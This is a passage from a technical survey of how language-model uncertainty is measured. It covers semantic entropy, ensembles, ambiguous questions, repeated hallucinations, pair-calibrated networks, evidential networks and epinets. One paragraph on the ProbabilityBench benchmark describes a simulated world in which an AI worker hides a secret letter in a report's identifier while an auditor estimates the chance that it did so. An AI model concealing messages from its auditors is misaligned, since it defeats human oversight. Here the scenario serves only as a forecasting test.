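DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, groups the answers. It reads the question together with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, so answers that differ in detail are kept separate. For example, "April 1912" and "1912" would count as different answers, because the second does not entail the first. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that the grouping was correct for 92.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, which has questions about a passage of text.

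In symbols, with c for a group of answers that share a meaning,

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the sum of p(y|x) over the answers y in c

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1.36 bits for the separate strings.

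Implementations differ in how they estimate these quantities from a few samples. The estimator printed in Kuhn and colleagues' paper weights every group equally, which taken literally would give about 1.74 bits for this example instead of 0.47. Other versions use each group's share of the samples as its probability. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when they have the same name.

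The original experiments used OPT, a family of open models from 2022, with up to 30 billion parameters. On both datasets, semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was right more accurately than ordinary entropy, overlap in wording between samples, or the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. Its advantage grew with model size, and fewer than 20 samples were often enough. These models are now several generations old, but the method is still a standard baseline.

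Kuhn and colleagues describe the entropy of the output distribution as total uncertainty, and do not claim to have isolated epistemic uncertainty. They leave out mutual information because they want a method that works with existing, unmodified models. They also expect that an ensemble would probably do better, but training several independent foundation models often costs too much.

### Two theorems for questions with one right answer

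When only one answer, y*, is right, the distance from the truth is −log₂ p(y*). Tomov and colleagues use this to explain why entropy works on such questions. Their first theorem says that high entropy guarantees some minimum distance. Let δ be a level of entropy and let α be the highest probability that any single answer can have in a distribution with at least that much entropy. Then

if H(p) ≥ δ, then KL(p*||p) ≥ −log₂ α

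The reason is that a spread-out distribution has no room for a very probable answer, and this applies to the right answer as much as to any other. For K possible answers, α is the solution of

δ = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α)/(K − 1)]

The right-hand side is the entropy when one answer has probability α and the others share the rest equally. With four possible answers, the maximum entropy is 2 bits, where α is 0.25 and the distance is exactly 2 bits. At 1.5 bits of entropy, α is about 0.65 and the distance is at least 0.63 bits. At 1 bit, α is about 0.81 and the distance is at least 0.30 bits. A model can therefore have moderate entropy and still give the right answer most of the time.

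Low entropy can't give a similar guarantee, because a model may be certain of a wrong answer. The second theorem limits how often this can happen. Let γ be the lowest probability that the leading answer can have when the entropy is at most δ, where δ is no more than 1 bit. Let L be the model's average loss, which here means the average of −log₂ p(y*) over all questions. Then

Pr(KL(p*||p) ≤ −log₂ γ, given H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−log₂(1 − γ) × Pr(H(p) ≤ δ)]

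The proof uses the total loss to limit how many questions can have low entropy and a wrong leading answer. On each such question, the right answer has a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the question adds at least −log₂(1 − γ) to the total loss. A model with a small average loss therefore cannot have many such questions.

For example, if the entropy is at most 0.47 bits, the leading answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the loss is at least 3.32 bits. When the average loss is 0.5 bits and 80 per cent of questions have entropy this low, the theorem guarantees that the leading answer is right on at least 81 per cent of those questions. If the average loss is 1.5 bits, the guarantee falls to 44 per cent, and above about 2.7 bits there is no guarantee.

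The average loss has to come from the kind of question people will ask. A model may do well on a large set of trivia and badly on obscure medical facts, and then its overall average is little help in judging a confident medical answer. That would require measuring the loss on medical questions separately, with an answer key.

### Calibration and what further training does to it

Calibration gives a simpler version of the second guarantee. If a model's probabilities for whole answers are calibrated, the answers to which it gives a probability of at least 0.9 are right at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever its overall loss. A calibrated model's average loss also equals its average entropy on these questions, so it cannot have almost no entropy on every question unless it is almost always right.

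Further training a base model to follow instructions can break this relation. The earlier finding that instruction-tuned models have zero entropy on most questions suggests that this training removes real variation. On two sets of ambiguous questions, Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were also substantially further from the true answer distribution than their base models. They did not measure calibration directly, but a model that has zero entropy on most questions and gets many of those wrong cannot be calibrated.

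The damage also appeared on TriviaQA, where it matters more to the case for sampling. Tomov and colleagues measured how well each score ranks questions by the model's distance from the truth. They used concordance, which is the chance that, of two questions with different scores, the model is further from the truth on the one with the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. After instruction tuning, semantic entropy's concordance fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Three models are too few to establish how general the effect is.

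Some developers have tried to restore the lost variation. Spectrum tuning, for example, is a form of training meant to preserve a range of valid answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models trained this way. Uncertainty scores predicted these models' errors only marginally better than they predicted the errors of the ordinary versions.

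### What happens when several answers are right

The two theorems no longer apply when a question has more than one right answer. A model may then have high entropy because its forecast is correct, or low entropy because it leaves out answers it should give. To see how much this matters, Tomov and colleagues ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same three models on TriviaQA and on two sets of ambiguous questions, MAQA* (468 questions, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?") and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions). The estimated true distribution has an average entropy of about 1.6 bits on MAQA* and 0.9 bits on AmbigQA*.

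For each question, they drew 30 samples at the model's default settings and grouped them by meaning. If a right answer never appeared, they set its probability to 0.01, so no distance on TriviaQA could be much more than 6.6 bits. They compared semantic entropy with six other scores:

- Maximum sentence probability uses only the probability of the single most likely string.
- SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", gives more weight to the words and samples that matter most for the meaning.
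- Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's next answer changes. Its designers intended it for questions with several right answers.
- Two kinds of probe, one linear and one a small neural network, predict the distance from the model's internal states.
- Ensemble mutual information measures the disagreement among the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

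The table gives the range of concordance across the three model families. The MAQA* and AmbigQA* columns combine base and instruction-tuned models.

| Score | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruction-tuned | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.74–0.79 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.79–0.86 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
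| Iterative prompting | 0.80–0.90 | 0.69–0.81 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.73 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every score, including iterative prompting, did worse on the ambiguous questions. The ensemble had the highest concordance on TriviaQA after instruction tuning, when samples from single models had become less informative, but it did no better than guessing on MAQA*. The ensemble's row is not strictly comparable with the others because its score appears to rank the errors of the averaged forecast rather than those of any one model.

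The results on AmbigQA* are better when the task is only to separate distances above 1 bit from smaller ones. On this task, semantic entropy for the base Gemma 12B model had an AUROC of 0.75 on AmbigQA*, compared with 0.93 on TriviaQA and 0.56 on MAQA*. AUROC here is the chance that a question with a larger distance has higher semantic entropy than a question with a smaller one. Tomov and colleagues attribute the higher values on AmbigQA* mostly to questions whose true distribution is close to a single answer.

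The scores get worse as the number of possible correct answers grows. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores correlate *negatively* with the distance. We would expect this if several answers are about equally likely, because a confident forecast must then be wrong and a spread-out one may be right. An analyst who knew how ambiguous a question was could reverse the interpretation of the scores, but that information is usually missing.

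Larger models don't solve the problem. For base Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.85, 0.91 and 0.93 on TriviaQA, where questions have one answer. On MAQA*, where they have several, it fell from 0.69 to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so high entropy does indicate ignorance. Large models have learned more of the right answers, and more of their remaining entropy comes from there being several. If this is correct, sampling becomes less informative about questions with many answers as models improve, even though it becomes more informative about questions with one.

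### Why an ensemble can disagree and still be right

As explained earlier, strong disagreement in an ensemble implies a large distance from the truth when there is only one right answer. Weak disagreement makes a small distance likely if the members are accurate on average, because the loss of the average forecast is no greater than the members' average loss:

−log₂ p̄(y*) ≤ average of −log₂ pᵢ(y*)

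If the members are accurate and confident, their entropies are close to zero, so mutual information nearly equals the entropy of the average, p̄. The second theorem then applies to p̄.

The earlier example of an ensemble whose members are each certain of a different answer shows that this can fail for ambiguous questions. It can fail for any ensemble, because the average forecast is a valid probability distribution and so could be the true answer distribution. The distance between the two would then be zero, however strongly the members disagree.

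The proof shows only that such a case is possible. Three models are very unlikely to each be certain of a different answer and have an average that exactly matches the real frequencies. The concordance of about 0.50 on MAQA* is more important evidence because it shows that disagreement also failed to track distance on real questions. However, that result comes from only one ensemble, whose three members differ in size, design and training data.

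### Whether Wikipedia can supply the true probabilities

These results for ambiguous questions all depend on the estimate of p*, which is the weakest part of the study. Tomov and colleagues counted matches in about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia and used a language model to check whether each matching passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

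With 88 passages in total, each of these probabilities has a standard error of about 0.05 even if the passages are a random sample. A more basic problem is that the counts only estimate how often people write about each answer. Fewer passages mention oxygen than fuel, but that does not make oxygen a less correct answer. The study also excludes any question with a listed answer that no passage matched, which may leave out the obscure facts that models are least likely to know.

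Tomov and colleagues checked their counts by repeating the procedure with two much larger text collections, RedPajama and The Pile, and got similar distributions and scores. They also found that models come closer to p* on questions with higher counts, as expected if text frequencies shape the forecasts. When they allowed for uncertainty in the counts, semantic entropy for Gemma 12B did even worse on MAQA*, with its concordance falling from 0.55 to as low as 0.50. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of Wikipedia. But the counts from all three collections measure frequency in text, so their agreement can't show that frequency is the right standard.

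A benchmark with exact probabilities would avoid this problem. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is one such benchmark, built from three simulated worlds. The model reads a short memo and predicts a yes-or-no outcome. A fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts, but the memo includes only some of them. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden facts that fit the memo gives the exact probability of the outcome.

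In one of the worlds, an AI worker hides a secret letter in a report's identifier half the time. The auditor knows only that the secret letter lies in a range of m letters. If the letter at the relevant place in the identifier falls within that range, the probability that the worker hid the secret there is 26/(26 + m), or about 0.87 for a range of four letters. Otherwise, the probability is zero. Calculating these probabilities doesn't require counting anything in a text collection.

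Dai and colleagues tested 16 models, giving each one 25 past cases with their outcomes before it made predictions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on average when predicting which papers reviewers would accept, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. Seeing more past cases did not always improve predictions. GPT-5.6 Luna's mean distance from the true probabilities rose from about 0.29 to 0.59 bits as the number of past review cases increased from 0 to 50.

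These scores are based on the probabilities that models state when asked, which may differ from how often they would give each answer under repeated sampling. The scores therefore do not show whether semantic entropy would track the distance from an exact p*. The memos also follow fixed templates and have only two possible outcomes, so the task is closer to forecasting from a case file than to answering open-ended factual questions.

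### Predicting wrong answers instead of distance

Many users don't care whether a model's answers match the true frequencies as long as the answer they receive is right. Ambiguity is less of a problem by this standard. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and a third leaves out information needed to answer it. This keeps the topics similar across the three types, unlike a comparison between TriviaQA and MAQA*.

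They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, by discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the accuracy of the rest improved. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several. It therefore kept nearly three quarters of its score, whereas its ability to rank distances on MAQA* almost disappeared.

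The remaining loss occurs because the method penalises a model for knowing more correct answers. If a model knows ten desert animals and names each with equal probability, every answer has a probability of 0.1 and a surprise of 3.3 bits, although all ten are right. The score for asking models to state their confidence in words fell even more with this change, from 0.611 to 0.262, although it fell less for GPT-4.1.

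Questions with missing information instead produced lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers did, because the models almost never asked what the user meant. They usually chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. On a mixture of complete and incomplete questions, semantic entropy scored 0.444. Goloburda and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, so it is unclear how far these figures apply to them.

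Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar difference with the same kind of measure. For Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy scored 0.641 on TriviaQA and 0.421 on the original AmbigQA dataset. One of their examples is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. The acceptable answers are 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The model's leading answer was right, but because its samples varied, an error predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of a mistake at 73.8 per cent.

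When they added an estimate of how ambiguous each question was, the scores rose to 0.513 on AmbigQA and 0.759 on TriviaQA. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16 per cent of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, which may explain why the estimate helped there too. TriviaQA is therefore only an approximate test of questions with one right answer, and the real advantage of such questions may be larger than the comparison with MAQA* shows.

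However, an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, who created the MAQA questions, found that entropy and agreement between answers remained good guides to a model's ignorance even when a question had several right answers (cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues). That study asked models to list all the valid answers at once, while Tomov and colleagues asked for one at a time. A model that lists every answer doesn't have to choose among them at random, which reduces variation unrelated to ignorance.

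### When every sample has the same wrong meaning

Even on questions with one right answer, sampling fails to reveal a mistake that the model repeats. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question at temperature 1. Among questions with hallucinated (false or invented) answers, the share for which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39 per cent on AmbigQA to 99 per cent on a set of summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples fall into one group.

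The highest figures probably overstate how often the answers meant the same thing. Pawar and colleagues represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, instead of testing for mutual entailment. Two summaries that differ in a single amount can easily end up in the same group, although neither entails the other. In the financial summaries, many of the names and figures were deliberately similar.

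The results for GPT-5.4 support this suspicion. Ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on the financial summaries, about the same as guessing. A measure based on how similar the same samples are, without sorting them into groups, reached 0.750. The samples evidently contained useful variation that the grouping had removed. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, switching measures raised the AUROC only from 0.481 to 0.549. There the samples seem to have been nearly identical whether the answer was right or wrong.

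Raising the temperature made a few of the repeated answers diverge. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 89 to 79 per cent as the temperature rose.

Token probabilities still carry some information when the answers all agree. For instance, two samples may give the same wrong date, while the model gives that date a high probability in one and a lower one in the other. Pawar and colleagues combined this variation in confidence between samples with the average uncertainty about each token into a single score. Among questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, the median score was higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven datasets.

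For GPT-5.4, this combined score had an AUROC of 0.745 on SQuAD and 0.721 on a set of finance and law questions, compared with 0.481 and 0.507 for semantic entropy. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate for each token, so the only usable part of the score was the variation in confidence between samples. Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

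Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reached the opposite conclusion about token probabilities in much smaller models. In models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, token entropy was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, whether the answers were right or wrong. Semantic entropy still varied in many of these cases. In one example, five samples gave the answers D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.92 bits, although the reported token entropy was zero.

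These two measurements are hard to reconcile. If the leading one-letter answer had a probability of 0.999, five samples would all agree about 99.5 per cent of the time. The token entropy probably describes something other than the distribution that produced the samples. The study also used only 20 to 50 questions for each combination, and several models scored below chance on multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence against token probabilities. However, Gemma 3 1B is a clear case of repeated error. It gave consistent answers on all five datasets and was often wrong, so its semantic entropy almost never flagged a mistake.

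Token probabilities have the same weakness when the model is confident at every step. In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, 21 to 56 per cent (depending on the dataset) of the hallucinated answers with only one meaning had a lower token-based score than the typical sound answer.

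## What a single network can reveal beyond its answer distribution

The argument against repeated sampling applies to anything an analyst can compute from the answer distribution p for one prompt. But a network can also predict a second answer after reading a first, and its internal states may contain information that never reaches the output. Researchers have tried to use both to measure epistemic uncertainty without building a second model.

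### Predicting one answer after seeing another

One toss of a trick coin with two identical faces reveals the next toss, while one toss of a fair coin does not help to predict it. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) base a training method on this difference in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They collect two independent answers, y₁ and y₂, to each input, and train a network to predict y₁ from the input alone and y₂ from both the input and y₁. They call using y₁ "cheating" because a network that already knew the true answer distribution would gain nothing from it.

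Both answers have to come from the true distribution p*, for example from two experts who label the same image separately. Two samples from the model cannot replace them, because they are independent draws from the model's distribution p whether p is right or wrong.

Networks treat some different inputs alike. For example, a network may give many different coins the same forecast, and it is calibrated if that forecast equals the average true probability in the group. Calibration does not measure how much the true probabilities vary within the group. Second-order calibration also requires the network to estimate this variation correctly, as the variance of the true probability p*(y) for each answer y and the covariance of the true probabilities for each pair of answers. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated at predicting pairs exactly when the forecasts and covariances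 derived from its pair predictions are second-order calibrated.

For a single answer, the proof takes a few lines. If an input's true probability for y is p*(y), two independent answers are both y with probability p*(y)². A network that is calibrated on pairs must therefore give the pair (y, y) a probability equal to the group's average of p*(y)². Subtracting the square of the average leaves the variance:

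variance of p*(y) = p(y, y) − p(y)² = p(y) [p(y|y) − p(y)]

where p(y|y) is the probability of y as the second answer when the first was also y.

For the fair coin, seeing heads doesn't change the forecast for the next flip, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin with two identical faces, one head makes another certain, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the coin instead has a probability of heads of either 0.9 or 0.1, one head raises the probability of another to 0.82, and the variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals 0.4 squared because both possible probabilities are 0.4 away from the forecast of 0.5.

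The variance also limits how far the forecast is likely to be from the true probability. Among inputs with a variance of at most v, the true probability lies within √(v/0.05) of the forecast at least 95 per cent of the time. This margin is 0.1 when v is 0.0005. When v is 0.25, the margin is greater than 1, so it doesn't rule out any probability.

Since p(y|y) cannot exceed 1, the variance cannot exceed p(y)(1 − p(y)). An answer with a probability of 0.98 therefore has a variance below 0.02, even if the answer is wrong. The formula can't expose a confident error in a badly calibrated network. Calibration protects against such errors by keeping them infrequent.

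For text, where any one sentence has a tiny probability, Johnson and colleagues use a ratio instead:

confidence = p(y) / p(y|y)

If the network is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the true distribution would never produce is at most 1 minus the average confidence. A forecast of heads has a confidence of 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the trick coin, and half of all trick coins indeed never land heads.

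### Tests on images, digits of pi and a frozen lake

The first test used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph labeled by at least 50 people. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on pairs of these labels and used 5,000 other images to compare the predicted variance with the actual squared error of the forecasts. In a harder version, they divided every class into three arbitrary subclasses, which added aleatoric uncertainty, and scrambled the central pixels in a fixed way. Because the scrambling is reversible, the uncertainty it adds is entirely epistemic.

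The table shows the results, averaged over eight training runs and summed over the classes. Calibration error is the average mismatch between predicted variance and squared error after grouping similar predictions. SNGP is a network design that helps a model represent how different two inputs are. Epinets and evidential networks are competing methods that learn from each label separately.

| Method | Predicted variance | Squared error | Calibration error | Predicted variance, harder | Squared error, harder | Calibration error, harder |
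|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |

The pair-trained SNGP predicted its own error almost exactly in both versions, while an ensemble of eight ordinary networks underestimated its own. The SNGP also classified 94.9 per cent of the original images correctly, matching the best of the other methods. The comparison is fair in that the rival methods trained on the same pairs of labels, although they treated them as separate examples. However, the small data set caused some overfitting, and the pair-trained networks needed an extra penalty to prevent negative variances.

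The second test uses a setup closer to a chatbot. A language model with 19 million parameters learned to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi" with a randomly chosen true statement. The statement could give the digit, spell it, count the letters in its name or say whether it is odd or even. Early digits appeared in training far more often than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others.

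For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the statement that the digit is even had a confidence score of 0.53, and a statement that spelled out "seven" scored 0.094. These are close to one half and one tenth, the right values for someone who has no idea what the digit is. For digit 236, which the model had learned, most true statements scored between 0.9 and 1.2.

Johnson and colleagues then drew 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. Keeping the statements with confidence closest to 1 gave a rate of false statements similar to or lower than selecting them by token probability or by repeated sampling. The repeated-sampling method favoured statements whose meaning recurred among 10 or all 120 samples. It is weak here because it treats "it's odd" and "it's spelled with five letters" as different answers even when both are true.

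A few malformed statements had confidences of around 10,000, which is impossible for a calibrated model, so the filter checks for values near 1 rather than just high ones.

In the third test, a model with 85 million parameters imitated experts who cross a small grid with a frozen lake in the middle. One of the lake's nine squares is unsafe. The experts always know which one and avoid it, but the model sees it only half the time. When the square is hidden, seeing one expert cross the lake tells the model that the route is safe, and so makes it more likely that the other expert took the same route. The model's confidence in such a route is therefore low. When the required confidence was within 0.05 of 1, the method rejected the routes across the lake and kept those around it. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and they show sample routes but give no error rate. The strict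 threshold also occasionally rejected safe routes when the unsafe square was visible.

These results require two independent answers to the same input, which ordinary text rarely provides, and a model that is calibrated over pairs of answers. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues make up for poor calibration by using a separate set of pairs to estimate how much to widen the margins, and the result holds whatever the true probabilities are. They cite a 2020 proof by Barber that nobody can get tight margins of this kind from one outcome per input without further assumptions.

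Pairs also measure only the network's distance from the source of the answers. If all the experts share a misconception, their answers agree, and a network that has learned to repeat it will correctly output a variance of zero.

### More than two answers per input

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of X-rays for which a model gives a 50 per cent chance that the bone needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't. These cases match the two coins in the earlier example, but here two doctors who examined each scan independently would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

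Two answers per input are enough to find the variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. For example, suppose half the coins in one group land heads with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. In another group, 32 per cent always land heads, 32 per cent always land tails and 36 per cent are fair. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of tosses look the same. But the mutual information is 0.53 bits in the first group and 0.64 bits in the second, and it takes four tosses of each coin to tell the groups apart.

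Ahdritz and colleagues consider k independent answers per input. Their predictor gives a distribution over possible answer distributions. It is higher-order calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same prediction, the true answer distributions occur in the predicted proportions. In that case, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the average entropy of the true distributions in the group, and the mutual information equals their average divergence from their mean. Mutual information then describes variation in the true answer distributions, which disagreement among plausible models does not do by itself.

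Calibration on k answers approaches this ideal slowly. For yes-or-no questions, it guarantees that the predicted probabilities are within 1/(2√k) of the true ones on average, which is still 0.05 with 100 answers per input. But two answers are enough if variance is the measure of uncertainty, and Ahdritz and colleagues show that fairly small k can also give useful estimates of entropy for yes-or-no questions.

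They also describe a way to add this information to an existing model. An analyst groups the inputs by the model's forecast, samples inputs from each group, collects k answers to each sampled input, and uses the observed mixture as the group's new prediction. For two answers per input, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty, their bound implies that about 1,000 inputs per group are enough when there are two possible answers, and about 8,200 when there are ten. Open-ended text has far too many possible answers for this bound to help unless someone first reduces them to a few categories.

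Some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once, so we can never get a second answer. But when a small model learns to imitate a large one, the large model's distribution is the truth by definition, and we can draw as many independent answers from it as we want.

### Evidential networks and the limits of single outcomes

Evidential networks are meant to learn a distribution over probabilities from ordinary data, with one outcome per input. For K possible answers, the network outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution. The forecast for an answer is its α divided by the sum of all K values, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. For a coin, the values (1, 1) make every probability of heads equally plausible, while (100, 100) concentrate the distribution near 0.5.

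A common training loss is the average loss of probabilities drawn from this distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that it encourages false certainty. This is easy to see with squared error. Let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let θ be the probability of heads, with a mean of θ̄ under the network's distribution. The average loss is then

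(y − θ̄)² + variance of θ

The second term adds to the loss whatever the outcome, so the network always minimizes its expected loss by reporting no variance. After two heads in three tosses, it should put all its weight on θ = 2/3, just as it should after 2,000 heads in 3,000 tosses.

A penalty for moving away from a prior distribution prevents this collapse. With logarithmic loss and a penalty applied once to the whole data set, the best distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which narrows as the network sees more tosses. If the designer instead adds the penalty to every toss, with weight λ, the best distribution is as wide as a posterior after 1/λ tosses, however many the network has seen. In both cases the reported uncertainty depends partly on the designer's choices, and Bengs and colleagues argue that there is no objectively correct amount of epistemic uncertainty for the network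 to learn.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), the same researchers generalise the result and conclude that there seems to be no loss function that makes a network report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully in the way that ordinary losses make it report probabilities. In the two-coin example, if a loss compares a report with a single toss, someone who believes the coin is fair and someone who believes it has two identical faces expect the same loss from any given report, so the loss can't give both of them a reason to report honestly. A loss on pairs of tosses can, because the first person expects two heads with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5.

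When annotators in the CIFAR-10H test disagreed between a few classes, the evidential network's training penalty pushed its forecast towards an even spread over all ten, including classes that nobody had chosen. This explains much of the network's large error. Its variance estimate also cannot exceed about 0.02 per class, which is too low to reflect an error of that size.

### Epistemic neural networks

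In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues judge a model by its joint predictions, the probabilities it gives to combinations of answers to several inputs. Their method adds a small network, called an epinet, to a larger base network. The epinet takes a random input, called the index, and changing the index changes the forecast slightly. Keeping the index fixed across several inputs gives one consistent set of forecasts, and the spread across many values of the index measures epistemic uncertainty. An epinet is in effect an ensemble whose members share all their weights and differ only in one input.

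Joint prediction in this sense involves answers to different inputs, while Johnson and colleagues predict two answers to the same input. Epinets also learn from one answer per input, so they need no special data, but the theory behind them assumes that a process of a known form generated the data. In the CIFAR-10H test, the epinet predicted a variance of 0.015 when the squared error was 0.071. Johnson and colleagues copied many of the epinet's settings from its developers' CIFAR-10 model but used a different base network, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

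Evidence on large language models is scarcer. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) report in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that researchers had generally tested epinets on simple classification tasks and on models with at most 100 million parameters, with limited success elsewhere.

### Copying and learning in ordinary language models

The variance formula requires a model trained on pairs of independent answers, which an ordinary language model is not. If we put an answer in an ordinary model's prompt and repeat the question, the probability of that answer may rise only because the model was trained on documents, where a statement that appears once is likely to appear again, whether or not it told the reader anything new.

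Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, and 0.8 after a sentence reporting an earlier head. The formula gives a variance of 0.15, although a fair coin's probability of heads is already known. The same two numbers would be sensible for someone who suspected that the coin was biased. The probabilities alone therefore can't show whether the model has inferred something about the coin or continued a pattern in the text. Such copying may also be one reason iterative prompting, which relies on a similar change in the next answer, did poorly on the ambiguous questions that Tomov and colleagues used.

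To separate copying from learning in their language-model study, Ahdritz and colleagues first trained a small model on artificial yes-or-no questions, each marked as one of two types. One type had fixed answers that the model could memorise, while the other type's answers changed at random each time. After training, the model copied an answer given in its prompt, even a wrong one, if the question was of the fixed type, and ignored the answer if the question was of the random type. A network can therefore learn to copy only when an answer carries information, at least if every question has a clear label.

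For real text, they devised the following test:

1. Take a prompt and list the model's most probable next tokens.
2. For each of these tokens, build a new text that contains the prompt, the token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the prompt again.
3. Measure the entropy of the model's next prediction in each new text and keep the lowest value.

A low value means that the model readily adopts a suggested token, which is taken as a sign of missing knowledge. The test was run on tokens about which a small model was unsure, and the uncertainty was counted as epistemic if a much larger model was confident. For LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from 2023, the AUROC for detecting epistemic uncertainty was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's ordinary entropy.

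Without the document marker, one of these results fell from 0.68 to 0.56. This fits the worry about copying, since only a separate document resembles an independent second answer. The test failed on Pythia, a family of open research models, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, so a prompt that works for one family of models may measure nothing in another.

### Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, place such tests in a more general theory. They consider prompts with several worked examples followed by a new question. The model adds examples of its own to the prompt before answering. Epistemic uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best answer without the added examples, minus the average expected loss of the best answer with them.

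Suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0. For the coin with two identical faces, the expected loss is 0.5 before any toss and zero after one imagined toss, so the reducible part is 0.5. For the fair coin, the expected loss stays at 0.5, so the reducible part is zero. The imagined tosses show only how much real tosses would reduce the expected loss according to the model's own forecast, and they add no facts about the coin.

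This works exactly if the model predicts like a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent draws from a process with some unknown feature θ. As the number of imagined examples grows, the measure then approaches the standard one, which is the mutual information when the loss is logarithmic. With few examples, it is a lower bound on the standard measure. Johnson and colleagues and the language-model study by Ahdritz and colleagues both use a special case, in which the same question is repeated.

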